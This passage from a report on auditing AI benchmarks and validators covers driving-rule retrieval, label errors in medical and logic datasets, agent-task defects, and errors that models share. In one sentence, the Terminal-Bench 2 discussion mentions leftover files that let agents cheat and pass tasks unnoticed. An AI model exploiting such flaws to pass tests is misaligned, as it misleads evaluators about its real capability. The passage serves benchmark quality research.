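Fairly recent models also still have trouble establishing the facts of a scene. In *OmniTraffic* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.4% of questions about traffic scenes correctly, compared with 92.9% for ten people with no special expertise. Questions about the meaning of signals were among the harder ones. If a model mistakes a red light for a green one, it will reach the wrong answer even when it applies the correct rule.

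### Finding the right rule

Supplying the rule helps only if it is the right one. Ma, Zhang and colleagues had five small models search official rule books and use the five most relevant passages. This added only about three to five percentage points to their scores with step-by-step reasoning. In *GEODRIVE-BENCH*, where the models received the exact section behind each question, the gain was 12 points or more. Imperfect search probably explains much of this gap, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

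*Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more careful search method called DriveReg. A vision-language model describes the scene and writes a search query. A program finds the paragraphs in that city's traffic rules that are closest in meaning to the query, then picks out the most relevant sentences. GPT-4o, a language model, uses these sentences to judge each possible action. For Boston, the texts searched include the city's traffic rules, Massachusetts law, the state driving manual and 12 court cases. One rule requires drivers to keep to the right-hand lane unless they are overtaking or about to turn left, and models without access to this rule often overlook it.

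The researchers tested DriveReg on scenarios from Boston, Los Angeles and Singapore. The table shows how often it correctly judged whether an action was legal.

| Scenarios | GPT-4o alone | DriveReg |
|---|---|---|
| Written, ordinary | 91% | 98% |
| Written, hard | 86% | 99% |
| Real, Boston | 86% | 94% |
| Real, Los Angeles | 91% | 95% |
| Real, Singapore | 84% | 91% |

DriveReg did better on written scenarios than on real ones, partly because it sometimes misread the pictures, for instance by mistaking a solid lane marking for a broken one. In 20 hard scenarios from Boston, the search found every rule that applied, while two older keyword methods did so in 50% and 60% of them. Twenty cases are too few to rely on, since a method that fails 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting all 20 right.

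Cai and colleagues judge whether an action is legal separately from whether it is safe. Accelerating towards an empty pedestrian crossing, for example, can be legal but unwise. Labels need the same distinction, because "correct action" could mean either. The situation list in *GEODRIVE-BENCH* sometimes mixes law and custom. Its expected action for pedestrian crossings in India is to yield by law but to "slow and assert with mixed traffic" in practice. A developer has to decide whether a label describes the law or local practice before anyone can check it.

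Matching traffic rules between countries by section number can also retrieve the wrong rule. Section 11 of the handbook in *GEODRIVE-BENCH* covers box junctions for China but no-stopping zones for the United Kingdom. Matching by words can fail too, because the Japanese counterpart of an American right turn is a left turn. People in Japan drive on the left, so neither turn crosses oncoming traffic.

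### A procedure for reusing labels abroad

No study has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step addresses a weakness in the methods above.

1. Supply the rule. Use the place of intended use to look up the national, regional and city rules in force, take the wording from the official text, and store it with its date next to the labelled pair. Do the same for the place where the clip comes from.
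2. Verify that it is the right rule. Ask a model that can't see the label whether the rule covers this place, date, type of vehicle and situation. To test this check, give it about 100 wrong rules on purpose, half on another topic and half on the right topic but from another country, and count how many it catches.
3. Have the validator work out the answer twice from the same scene facts, once under the home country's rule and once under the destination's. Don't show it the stored label, and let it answer "none of these" or "cannot tell".
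4. Compare the two answers with the label, as in the table below, and send every change to a local expert.

| Answer under the home rule | Answer under the destination's rule | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the label | Same as the label | Keep the pair and include it in random checks |
| Same as the label | Different | Send it to a local expert, with the new answer as a suggestion |
| Different from the label | Any | Check the label and the scene facts before considering the destination |
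| Same as the label | "None of these" or "cannot tell" | Look for a missing rule or fact, then ask the expert |

The run under the American rule is a control. If the validator can't reproduce an American label with that rule, either the label is wrong or the validator has misunderstood the scene, in which case its answer under the Japanese rule means little.

Suppose a developer wants to use 1,000 American clips for Japan, and 40 of them have labels that are wrong under Japanese law. Given the American rule, the validator reproduces every label. Given the Japanese rule, it changes its answer for 36 of those 40 clips and, mistakenly, for 3% of the other 960. The expert then reviews about 65 clips instead of 1,000. Four wrong labels remain among the 935 or so clips for which the answer didn't change, and a random check of 100 of these would miss all four about 64% of the time. It is better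 to draw most of the 100 from situations where the two countries' rules differ, such as red lights and railway crossings.

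## Finding wrong labels and faulty test tasks

Some labels are wrong whatever the local traffic rules are, so looking up the rules won't correct them. Someone may have clicked the wrong button, a program may have applied a faulty formula to the right facts, or the recording may not contain enough information to determine the answer. The best evidence on how well models find such errors comes from medicine, logic and software, where researchers have audited benchmarks (published sets of test tasks) and had people check some of the results.

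### Working out the answer again without seeing the label

MedCalc-Bench is a set of 11,100 questions that ask a model to calculate one of 55 medical scores from a patient's notes. A medical score combines several facts about a patient into one number. For example, doctors can use the LACE score to estimate the risk that a patient will have to return to hospital. A patient scores 11 if they stayed four days (4 points), were admitted as an emergency (3), have other illnesses worth 2 points and visited the emergency department twice in the past six months (2).

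The benchmark's makers used GPT-4 to extract such facts from each note, and wrote a program for each score to calculate it from those facts. If GPT-4 misreads a note, one label is wrong, but a program that adds the same value twice can make the labels of many patients wrong.

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, checked the 1,047 test labels in three phases:

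1. Audit. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received the note, the question, the stored label and the record of how the makers had derived it. It could search the web for the scoring rule, and judged whether the label was correct. The researchers ran this five times per label and counted a label as a likely error if at least four runs rejected it.
2. Recomputation. The same model, with new instructions, received only the note and the question. It looked up the rule, extracted the facts and calculated the score, or answered "unknown" if the note lacked something it needed. The researchers kept an answer if at least four of five runs agreed on it. They also accepted three matching runs if one of the other two came close.
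3. Review by physicians. Three physicians took 50 of the disputed cases, one physician per case. In most cases they worked out the score from scratch, and they saw neither label.

The second phase uses blind recomputation, which means working out the correct answer without seeing the existing label or a validator's verdict, so a plausible but wrong label can't influence the result. The drawback is that a mismatch doesn't show what went wrong, whereas the audit does. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin. In another, the program for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted one value twice. Finding a faulty program is especially useful because one correction can fix many labels.

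Requiring four votes out of five to reject a label makes the audit cautious. Suppose a single run rejects 10% of correct labels and 80% of wrong ones, and the runs err independently. The voting rule then rejects only about 0.05% of correct labels, but it also catches fewer of the wrong ones, about 74%. Real runs of one model share many errors, so voting helps less than this.

The audit rejected 279 labels, or 26.6%. Recomputation gave these results:

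| Result of recomputation | Labels | Share of 1,047 |
|---|---|---|
| New answer matches the stored label to within 5% | 601 | 57.4% |
| New answer differs by more than 5% | 220 | 21.0% |
| "Unknown" | 66 | 6.3% |
| Too little agreement between runs | 160 | 15.3% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the labels are likely wrong or impossible to compute (the second and third rows combined). They call this a minimum because the 160 unresolved cases are probably harder and contain more errors.

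The 27% figure is a minimum only if the model was right in nearly all of the 286 disputed cases, and the physicians' answers suggest it wasn't. They agreed with the stored label in 10 of the 50 cases they reviewed. If the other disputed cases are similar, about 229 of the 286 stored labels are wrong, or 22% of the test set. Part of the difference comes from a looser standard, which counted small whole-number scores as agreeing with the physician's if they were off by one. A total of 27% or more is still plausible once the unresolved cases are included.

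The audit's 26.6% is weak confirmation, because both phases used the same model and two checks can reject the same number of labels without rejecting the same ones.

The answer "unknown" serves the same purpose as "cannot tell" for a driving clip. One question required a correction that applies to patients with high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low. Ye and colleagues suggest keeping such questions and changing the label to "not available", so that they test whether a system recognises that it can't answer. A developer of driving systems could similarly keep a clip labelled "the car ahead is braking" in which a lorry hides the brake lights, and relabel it "cannot tell".

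### What the physicians' 50 cases measure

The physicians agreed with the new label in 37 of the 50 cases (74%) and with the stored label in 10 (20%). The researchers drew these cases from a list ranked by how much the two labels disagreed, so the percentages don't estimate accuracy over the whole dataset. Where the labels match, both are right or both are wrong, so the gap in accuracy over the full dataset must be much smaller.

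For example, suppose both labels are right in 95% of the 601 matching cases and the physicians' results hold for all 286 disputed ones. The stored labels would then be about 71% accurate over these 887 cases, and the new ones about 88%. The 95% is assumed, because no physician checked any matching cases.

The new labels were also wrong in 13 of the 50 cases. A developer who replaced every disputed label automatically would fix many errors but add some new ones.

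Some of the disputed questions may not have a single right answer. Many notes cover weeks of treatment without indicating which day the score is for. The rule for calculating a score can also vary by date and place. For example, doctors compare opioid doses by converting them into an equivalent amount of morphine. Under older US guidance, they multiply a daily methadone dose above 60 mg by 12. The current multiplier is 4.7, so a daily dose of 80 mg converts to either 960 or 376 mg of morphine. Some states apparently still follow the older guidance.

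Wrong labels affected both testing and training. Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the stored labels, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected ones. The true gap is probably smaller, because a model similar to those tested produced most of the corrected labels, and the comparison leaves out the questions on which that model's runs disagreed.

The training result is more convincing because physicians supplied the answers. The researchers trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, one on stored labels and one on recomputed labels. On the physicians' 50 cases, the first scored 38.4% and the second 51.9%. The gap would be smaller on typical questions, because the choice of label matters most in these cases.

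### Judging a label and proposing a correction

Sentences and formulas are harder to compare than numbers because two correct ones can look completely different. This is a problem for the datasets FOLIO and MALLS, which pair English sentences with formulas in first-order logic, a notation that lets a computer draw conclusions from statements. One sentence in MALLS means that a holiday with beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities is relaxing, but the stored formula means the reverse, that every relaxing holiday has both.

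In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), two people trained in logic checked 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from the MALLS test set, which its makers had described as human-checked. They found wrong formulas in 42.5% of the FOLIO items and 42% of the MALLS items. In 9.1% of FOLIO cases and 7% of MALLS cases, they initially disagreed about whether a formula was correct, so another pair might get slightly different totals.

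The FOLIO figure also depends on what counts as an item. About a quarter of the items are stories of roughly six sentences, and a story counts as wrong if any sentence in it is wrong. If each wrong story has only one wrong sentence, about 18% of the sentences are wrong.

To find such errors with less work, Brunello and colleagues gave a model the sentence, the meanings of the symbols and the stored formula. The model answered "yes" if the formula was correct, "no" if it was wrong, or "?" if the sentence was ambiguous or the model was unsure. If it answered "no" or "?", it also wrote a replacement formula. People would then review the items from highest to lowest risk, starting with garbled replies, followed by "?", "no" and "yes".

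The best of three models, Google's Gemma 4 31B, marked only about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas as wrong. When its verdicts set the review order, reaching 90% accuracy required reviewing about 20% of the FOLIO items and 5% of the MALLS items. With its best instructions, the FOLIO figure fell to 17%, compared with 76% for reviewing the original items in random order. The choice of model matters a great deal, since even with its best instructions GPT-4o-mini required reviewing 46% of the FOLIO items and 37% of the MALLS items.

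These figures assume a reviewer who never makes a mistake, and they rely on unreviewed corrections. Raising FOLIO from 57.5% to 90% accuracy means fixing 32.5% of the items, but a person who reviews 20% can fix at most 20%, so the model's own replacements must account for the rest. On MALLS, they account for at least 27 of the 32 corrections needed. A developer who wants a person to approve every change would have to review at least about a third of either dataset to reach 90%.

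Accepting replacements without review is risky with a weaker model. Averaged over all three models and datasets, the final formula was correct for only 51% of the items marked "no". In the rest, the model either failed to fix a wrong formula or replaced a correct one with a wrong one.

The 3% also understates how many correct items end up in the review queue, because it excludes those marked "?". Gemma answered "yes" for around half of the items, and more than 97% of those were correct. Since 57.5% of all FOLIO formulas were correct, about one in six of the correct ones must have received an answer other than "yes". Reviewing them is still little extra work for finding most of the errors.

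### How many wrong formulas passed

False validations limit what a review of flagged items can achieve. If Gemma accepted half of the 275 FOLIO items and 3% of those were wrong, about four of the 117 wrong formulas passed. Even if people then corrected every flagged item, accuracy would be only about 98.5%.

The other models did worse. Across all three models, three datasets and every set of instructions, an average of 93.3% of the accepted formulas were correct. That average falls to about 90% without the control dataset, which had no wrong formulas to accept. If a model accepts half of the formulas in FOLIO and a tenth of those are wrong, about 14 wrong formulas get through, which limits accuracy to 95% however careful the reviewers are. The limit is lower if the model accepts more than half at the same error rate.

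Stricter instructions can produce a worse order of review than neutral ones, as Brunello and colleagues found when they told Gemma to assume that each formula was wrong until it had searched for flaws and found none. Having the model go through a checklist of four properties also made the order worse.

They also tested a version in which the model ignored the stored formula, wrote its own and then judged that. This did worse than judging the stored formula. But this version never compared the two formulas, which is how the MedCalc-Bench method reveals errors, so the result isn't good evidence against blind recomputation. Software can test whether two logical formulas are equivalent, so a developer could have the model write a formula without seeing the stored one, compare the two by program, and send mismatches to a person. They didn't test this combination.

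### Checking the parts of a test task against each other

Tests for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, have more parts that can be wrong. A typical task has an instruction, a reference solution, a grader that decides whether the agent passed, and an environment of files and software. Two of these parts can conflict even though each looks fine to a reviewer who reads it on its own. In a driving simulator, for instance, the instruction might require the car to stop before a railway line, while the grader fails any car that stands still for more than three seconds.

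*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which sends a task's solution, grader, instruction and environment to a model in a single request. The model examines them in that order, merges reports that a single fix would resolve, and cites the lines that support each report.

The researchers first used BenchGuard on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data analysis tasks. The benchmark's makers and nine subject experts had already reviewed these tasks in several rounds. BenchGuard found 12 defects that they had missed, and the makers confirmed all of them. One instruction named the wrong data file. Another specified a list of molecules in SMILES, a chemical notation, but the grader checked for the name of a drug, so an agent that followed the instruction would fail.

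The audits themselves produced the list of 12 defects, so the list shows that the method finds real problems but not what share of them it finds. BixBench, a set of biology tasks, allows a fairer test because experts had independently revised 17 of 50 tasks. Tu and colleagues split these revisions into 24 separate defects. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 13 of them (54.2%), and five models together found 20 (83.3%) for under $15.

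Pooling five models also produced 383 reports to read. Counting only defects that at least three models found would shorten the list, but it would leave just 11 of the 24 defects. Tu and colleagues took less than an hour to sort through the 272 reports that didn't even partly match an expert's revision. Of these reports, 24 described a serious contradiction between parts of a task, and removing duplicates left five possible new defects. So about 35% of the 383 reports matched a revision at least partly or pointed to a new contradiction. Most of the others were minor or disputed a reasonable choice.

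In one of the five, the reference program left out two samples that the instruction didn't mention. All five models noticed this, but the expert revision didn't cover it. Whoever wrote the program probably had a good reason for leaving them out and forgot that other people wouldn't know it.

### An audit of 34,285 tasks

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea on a much larger scale. In its system, Auto Benchmark Audit, one agent collects a benchmark's files and another checks them for conflicts. The system can use the task files alone or also read records of earlier attempts at the task.

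It used Claude Opus 4.7 to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, working only from the files, at about $0.60 a task. It flagged major issues in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. An issue is major if a competent person couldn't work out from the instruction what would pass, or if the grader tests for the wrong thing. The share of tasks with major issues ranged from 13.2% in mathematics, where most answers are numbers, to 42.2% in safety and alignment, where graders are more complex.

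The 25.7% counts what the auditor flagged, not confirmed defects. To estimate how many flags were right, the researchers compared them with lists of known defects. For Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, the list came from the maintainers, who had fixed 21 defects without seeing the audit. The table uses strict matching, which requires a finding to identify the same cause as the known defect. All results are for Claude Opus 4.6.

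| Benchmark | Method | Known defects | Recall (share of known defects found) | Precision (share of findings on the list) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Auto Benchmark Audit | 21 | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| BixBench | Auto Benchmark Audit | 24 | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| BixBench | BenchGuard | 24 | 54.2% | 38.7% |
| ScienceAgentBench | Auto Benchmark Audit | 12 | 83.3% | 40.7% |
| ScienceAgentBench | BenchGuard | 12 | 83.3% | not reported |

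The difference between the two methods on BixBench is only two defects, which is too few to say which is better.

Precision measured against an incomplete list of known defects is a lower bound, as long as the matches are correct. On Terminal-Bench 2, 14 of 24 findings (58%) matched the maintainers' list. The other ten count as errors, but some may be real defects that the maintainers hadn't noticed. If six were real, precision would be 20 of 24, or 83%.

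The bound covers only the findings in the calculation, and these comparisons leave out findings on tasks with no known defect. With BenchGuard on BixBench, 12 of the 31 findings on the revised tasks matched the experts' list. But the model produced 66 findings across all 50 tasks, and only 18% of those matched. Reviewers have to read all 66, so the developer should report the match rate both for the revised tasks and for all tasks.

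For Terminal-Bench 2, Wang and colleagues partly filled this gap by reviewing 11 findings on seven tasks that the maintainers hadn't changed. They fully confirmed eight, which together with the listed matches makes 22 of 35 findings (63%).

Recall measured against an incomplete list of defects can be higher or lower than true recall, because the missing defects may be harder or easier to find than the listed ones. One defect that the auditor missed on Terminal-Bench 2 was a set of leftover files that allowed agents to cheat. Such a defect is easy to overlook because an agent that exploits it passes the test, so nobody investigates.

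### What the human reviewers confirmed

Wang and colleagues also had people review a sample of findings directly, without relying on a list of known defects.

| Findings reviewed | Number | Fully confirmed | At least partly confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major, from task files alone | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor, from task files alone | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major, with records of attempts (SWE-bench Verified) | 25 | 92% | 96% |

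With 56 findings, the 95% confidence interval around 73% runs from about 60% to 83%. If 73% of the flagged tasks had a real major issue, the overall share would be roughly 19% instead of 25.7%. The true share could be somewhat higher, because many flagged tasks have more than one finding and only one has to be right for the task to count.

But the 56 findings came from 12 prominent benchmarks, none of which covered medicine or safety, the two areas where the auditor flagged the most. The reviewers also looked only at flagged issues, so their verdicts can't be used to estimate how many faulty tasks the auditor missed.

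Some evidence suggests that auditing from the files alone misses a lot. Wang and colleagues audited eight benchmarks both from the files alone and with records of attempts. On average, the files-only audit flagged only 53% of the major issues that the auditor found with the records. A record can show, for example, that a program the instruction tells the agent to use isn't installed.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

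SWE-bench Verified shows how long faulty tasks can remain in a benchmark after people have reviewed it. In SWE-bench, models try to fix real software problems, and a grader runs tests on the result. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) presented a subset of tasks that people had checked, to make the evaluation more reliable. This subset became a standard measure of progress.

By February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described the benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently and, according to Useful Machines, found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

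That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model had failed. But it amounts to 82 faulty tasks, so at least 16% of the 500 are faulty. Auto Benchmark Audit, working from files alone, flagged major issues in only 21 of the 500 and minor ones in another 36. The audit therefore missed at least 25 of OpenAI's 82, assuming both teams meant roughly the same by a fault.

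Faulty tasks matter more as models improve. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible to pass, they make up a tenth of the failures when a model solves half of the benchmark, and half of the failures when it solves 90%. Scores can rise quickly. OpenAI later reported that they went from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro in eight months. Auto Benchmark Audit had flagged major issues in 85 of that benchmark's 731 tasks, a higher share than in SWE-bench Verified.

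Contamination was the other reason for the retirement. The Decoder reports that three leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. Cross-checking the parts of a task doesn't reveal contamination, because the task itself may be sound. Contamination can also weaken blind recomputation, because a model that learned a benchmark's published labels in training may repeat a wrong label and appear to confirm it.

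When Wang and colleagues removed every task with a major or minor flag, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79.2% to 90.8%. This rise does not prove that the flagged tasks were faulty, because an auditor that simply flagged difficult tasks would have a similar effect. The researchers checked for this and found that the agent had passed many of the flagged tasks, so difficulty is unlikely to explain all the flags.

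### Choosing a procedure

Blind recomputation suits labels that follow from recorded facts by a known rule and are easy to compare, such as a number or a choice from a short list. For example, a label might record whether a car exceeded the speed limit or had priority at a junction. The method takes several model runs per item, so a developer with a large dataset could audit a few hundred labels first to see whether the error rate justifies checking the rest. If every fact is already stored as a number, ordinary code can recompute the labels instead.

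For written labels, such as a description of a scene or a reason for braking, it works better to have the model judge the stored label and propose a correction. Two people would rarely write the same sentence, so having the model write its own label without seeing the stored one, then comparing the two, would flag nearly every label. The developer should treat proposed corrections as suggestions until people have checked how often they are right. It is also worth testing the model on a small sample of known good and bad labels, as Brunello and colleagues advise for any new model or dataset.

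Cross-checking is for tasks whose correctness depends on several files, as it does in most simulator tests. It should ideally start before anyone runs the test, when there are no results for a grader change to invalidate. A second audit is worthwhile once a few systems have attempted the tasks, because the records of those attempts reveal faults that the files don't. This audit should include tasks that every system passed, since a grader that accepts wrong answers produces no failures to investigate.

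## How errors of the AI validator distort the data and the test results

An AI validator's errors can change a test result even when the system under test hasn't changed, because real validators make more errors on some kinds of items than on others. If a validator instead discarded one valid clip in ten at random, the test set would shrink, but the measured failure rate would stay about the same.

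### Losing the rare items

Suppose a test set has 1,000 valid clips, of which 900 show ordinary conditions and 100 show rare ones, such as fog at night. A driving system handles 98% of the ordinary clips and 60% of the rare ones correctly. The validator then wrongly discards 5% of the ordinary clips and half of the rare ones.

| | Clips before | Failures before | Clips after | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
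| Ordinary | 900 | 18 | 855 | 17.1 |
| Rare | 100 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 58 (5.8%) | 905 | 37.1 (4.1%) |

The measured failure rate falls from 5.8% to 4.1% even though the system has not changed. The validator looks good overall because it keeps 90.5% of the valid clips.

The same validator can also reverse a comparison between two systems. Suppose a second system is right on 97% of the ordinary clips and 75% of the rare ones. It fails on 5.2% of the full set, compared with 5.8% for the first system. But it fails on 4.2% of the remaining clips, compared with 4.1% for the first, so the developer would probably pick the wrong system.

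These figures assume that the validator discards clips at random within each group, which is probably too optimistic. Fog that hides a pedestrian from the driving system may also make the validator's answers about the conditions less certain, and one uncertain answer can be enough to reject the clip. If the driving system fails on 30 of the 50 discarded rare clips, instead of the expected 20, the measured failure rate drops to 3.0%.

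There seem to be no published measurements of how often AI validators discard rare but valid clips from driving tests. The closest evidence comes from filters for training data. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 automated filters on web pages that a classifier had labelled as either African American Language or mainstream American English. African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans speak. Some filters were small classifiers, and others used a language model to rate quality. Thirteen of the 16 gave the African American Language pages lower scores on average, so a developer who kept only high-scoring pages would tend to discard a larger share of them.

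Some of those low scores may be correct. In another web collection, native speakers checked pages that the same classifier had rated at least 80% likely to be in this variety. They found features of the variety in fewer than a third of these pages. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and musicians' names, which a quality filter should reject.

The makers of C4, a widely used web collection, removed every page that contained a word from a list of banned words. By the same study's counts, this removed about 8% of all pages but 37% of those that the classifier had labelled as African American Language. No AI model made these decisions, but the result shows that a filter that removes a small share of pages overall can still remove a large share of a small group.

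Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, report a similar problem with images. They trained models on up to 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, and on 5 billion pairs that another model had selected for quality. They conclude that quality filters disproportionately exclude cultural contexts, even at this scale. Their main filtered set kept only pairs with English text, so that restriction may explain part of the exclusion.

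Their results also suggest that common benchmarks are a poor way to notice that rare items are missing. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion unfiltered pairs made no significant difference on common Western-centric benchmarks. But with the same amount of computation, it raised one model's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7% at working out where pictures of household items came from.

A developer can look for this problem by comparing discard rates between groups of clips. The developer should group the clips using records that the validator didn't produce, such as position, time and weather data. If the validator discards 5% of daytime clips and 50% of foggy night clips, a person should check some of the discarded foggy clips to see whether they were really unfit. Another warning sign is a test score that rises every time someone cleans the data.

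Reporting the failure rate for each group separately helps, as does weighting the groups by their original sizes. In the example, the failure rates among the remaining clips are still 2% and 40%, and weighting them 900 to 100 gives 5.8% again. But this works only if the discards within each group are unrelated to failure. If 30 of the 50 discarded rare clips were failures, weighting gives 3.8% instead of 5.8%.

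*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that results can become biased when a judge is more accurate on some parts of the test set than on others. Its method includes the judge's error rates in the estimate, and one version lets those rates differ between parts of the set. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) suggests filtering some groups of data more heavily than others, but notes that it is often hard to tell which group an item belongs to. Grouping should be easier for driving clips, because the car can record the time and place of each one.

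### Errors that models share

A common safeguard is to run a validator several times and act only on a large majority. Suppose each of five runs gives the wrong verdict on 10% of items. If the runs err independently, the chance that at least four of them are wrong about the same item is

5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.05%

If all five runs are wrong about the same items, the chance is 10%, and the extra runs don't lower it. The table also shows a case in between, in which all the runs are wrong about the same 5% of items and err independently on the rest. Each run is still wrong 10% of the time.

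| How the runs err | Items out of 10,000 on which at least four runs are wrong |
|---|---|
| Independently | about 5 |
| Half of the errors shared | about 500 |
| All errors shared | 1,000 |

Voting removes nearly all independent errors, which vary randomly between runs, but it does not remove errors the runs share, such as a misunderstanding. Ye and colleagues, who relied on five runs of one model to recompute medical scores, acknowledge this limitation. Their runs shared a model and instructions, so voting would not catch a consistent misreading of a scoring rule.

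Using several different models helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen.

Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the formula is

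effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The average correlation (φ) was 0.391, which makes nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the equivalent number above 1/φ, about 2.6.

All nine models gave the same answer for 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and that answer was wrong for 9.1% of them. Kohli estimates that the error rate would be about 0.02% if the judges were independent. Some of the pairs counted as errors may have no clear answer, because the sample deliberately included many that people disagreed on. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation. On pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only about 2.7 independent votes. In another test, where the models chose the better of two replies and the correct choice was fixed, they were equivalent to 2.0.

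Choosing models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs of models from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Rewording the instructions hardly changed the number of effective votes, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9.

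The panel also beat its best member only on the first dataset, by a negligible 0.2 percentage points. On a second set of sentence pairs, the best model was right 84.2% of the time and the majority vote 77.7%. Giving more weight to the votes of more accurate judges barely helped. A developer with a limited budget would probably do better to find the best single validator and spend the rest on human review. But finding the best one also requires a sample of items that people have judged.

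Kohli's panel consists of models from 2025 or earlier, but newer models have the same problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The judges assessed essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. Judges with such different designs could reasonably have been expected to make different errors.

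Across 84 confident errors by Jev, one of the decision models, the three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer 96% of the time, whereas independent errors would have given about 50%. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated about 95% of Jev's confident errors. The human raters had disagreed with each other on most of these cases, so some of the supposed errors may be defensible. Repeated errors also occurred on cases where the raters were unanimous.

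This limits the accuracy of a popular way to save money, in which a cheap validator judges everything and passes only its uncertain verdicts to a better one. The cheap validator's confident verdicts stand, and the better one would often have made the same mistakes on those cases. With the usual fast models as the second stage, Rao and Callison-Burch found that such a combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight. The combination still often cut costs by more than half without losing accuracy.

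*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared errors, covers more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong option at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even if they came from different companies.

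Some of that agreement may come from faulty questions. If the stored answer is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer appear to share an error. The questions come from MMLU, and a recheck cited in Wang and colleagues' audit of 168 benchmarks found errors in 6.49% of MMLU items. If two models each get 20% of the questions wrong, faulty items could account for up to about a third of their errors. Faulty items might also explain part of the link with accuracy, since better models would more often agree on the true answer.

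*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher figures, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. These figures are harder to interpret because the error is the forecast minus the outcome, so part of the correlation comes from events that nobody could have predicted. For example, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

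Shared errors are a particular problem when the validator and the system under test are related. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company were more likely to give the same wrong answer, by about seven percentage points in one dataset and two in another. Grading models against one model's answers sometimes greatly overstated the accuracy of other models from the same company. A team that builds its driving system on a Qwen model should therefore be wary of using another Qwen model as its only validator, although switching companies won't remove most of the shared errors.

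These errors are hard to notice because the validators agree on them. A developer can find them by having people judge a sample that includes items all the validators accepted. In Kohli's data, about 200 items were enough for a stable estimate of the number of effective votes. The sample should cover subjects on which most models are weak, such as Japanese traffic rules, because the models are likely to make errors on the same items there.

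Another source of evidence is probably a better second check than another model. A rainfall record or a speed calculated from position data can be wrong, but its errors don't come from a language model misreading the picture. Human reviewers also seem to be more independent of one another than models are. Kohli estimates that simulated panels of ten people provide the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. However, the simulation drew answers from the pooled responses of many people, and a real team with the same training might make more errors in common.

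### When the test measures agreement with the validator

A validator that checks labels by working out its own answers can get an item wrong because it is too hard for it, and then flag the correct label as an error. If the developer replaces that label with the validator's answer, systems that make the same mistake will be scored as correct.

Suppose all 1,000 labels in a test are correct, but the validator gets 100 of the items wrong. System A is right on the other 900 and repeats the validator's wrong answer on 60 of the 100. System B is right on all 100 and on 880 of the other 900.

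| | Original labels | Flagged items deleted | Flagged labels replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90.0% | 100% | 96.0% |
| System B | 98.0% | 97.8% | 88.0% |

System B is much better, but it falls behind if the developer deletes the flagged items, and further behind if the developer relabels them instead. The validator would score 100% on either version of the cleaned test.

Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model's answers in place of the correct ones. Each judge tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understate that of stronger ones, because it marked a right answer wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. They recommend measuring the judge's errors against known correct answers, separately for each model it grades. These measurements matter more as systems improve, since a validator chosen last year may be weaker than the system it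 now helps to test.

Real labels also contain errors, so a change in scores after cleaning may reflect valid corrections, circularity or both. In the training experiment by Ye and colleagues, the model trained on Gemini's recomputed labels beat the one trained on the original labels by 8.7 percentage points on 887 test questions. But the answer key for those questions also came mostly from Gemini, so the test favours a model that learned to answer as Gemini does.

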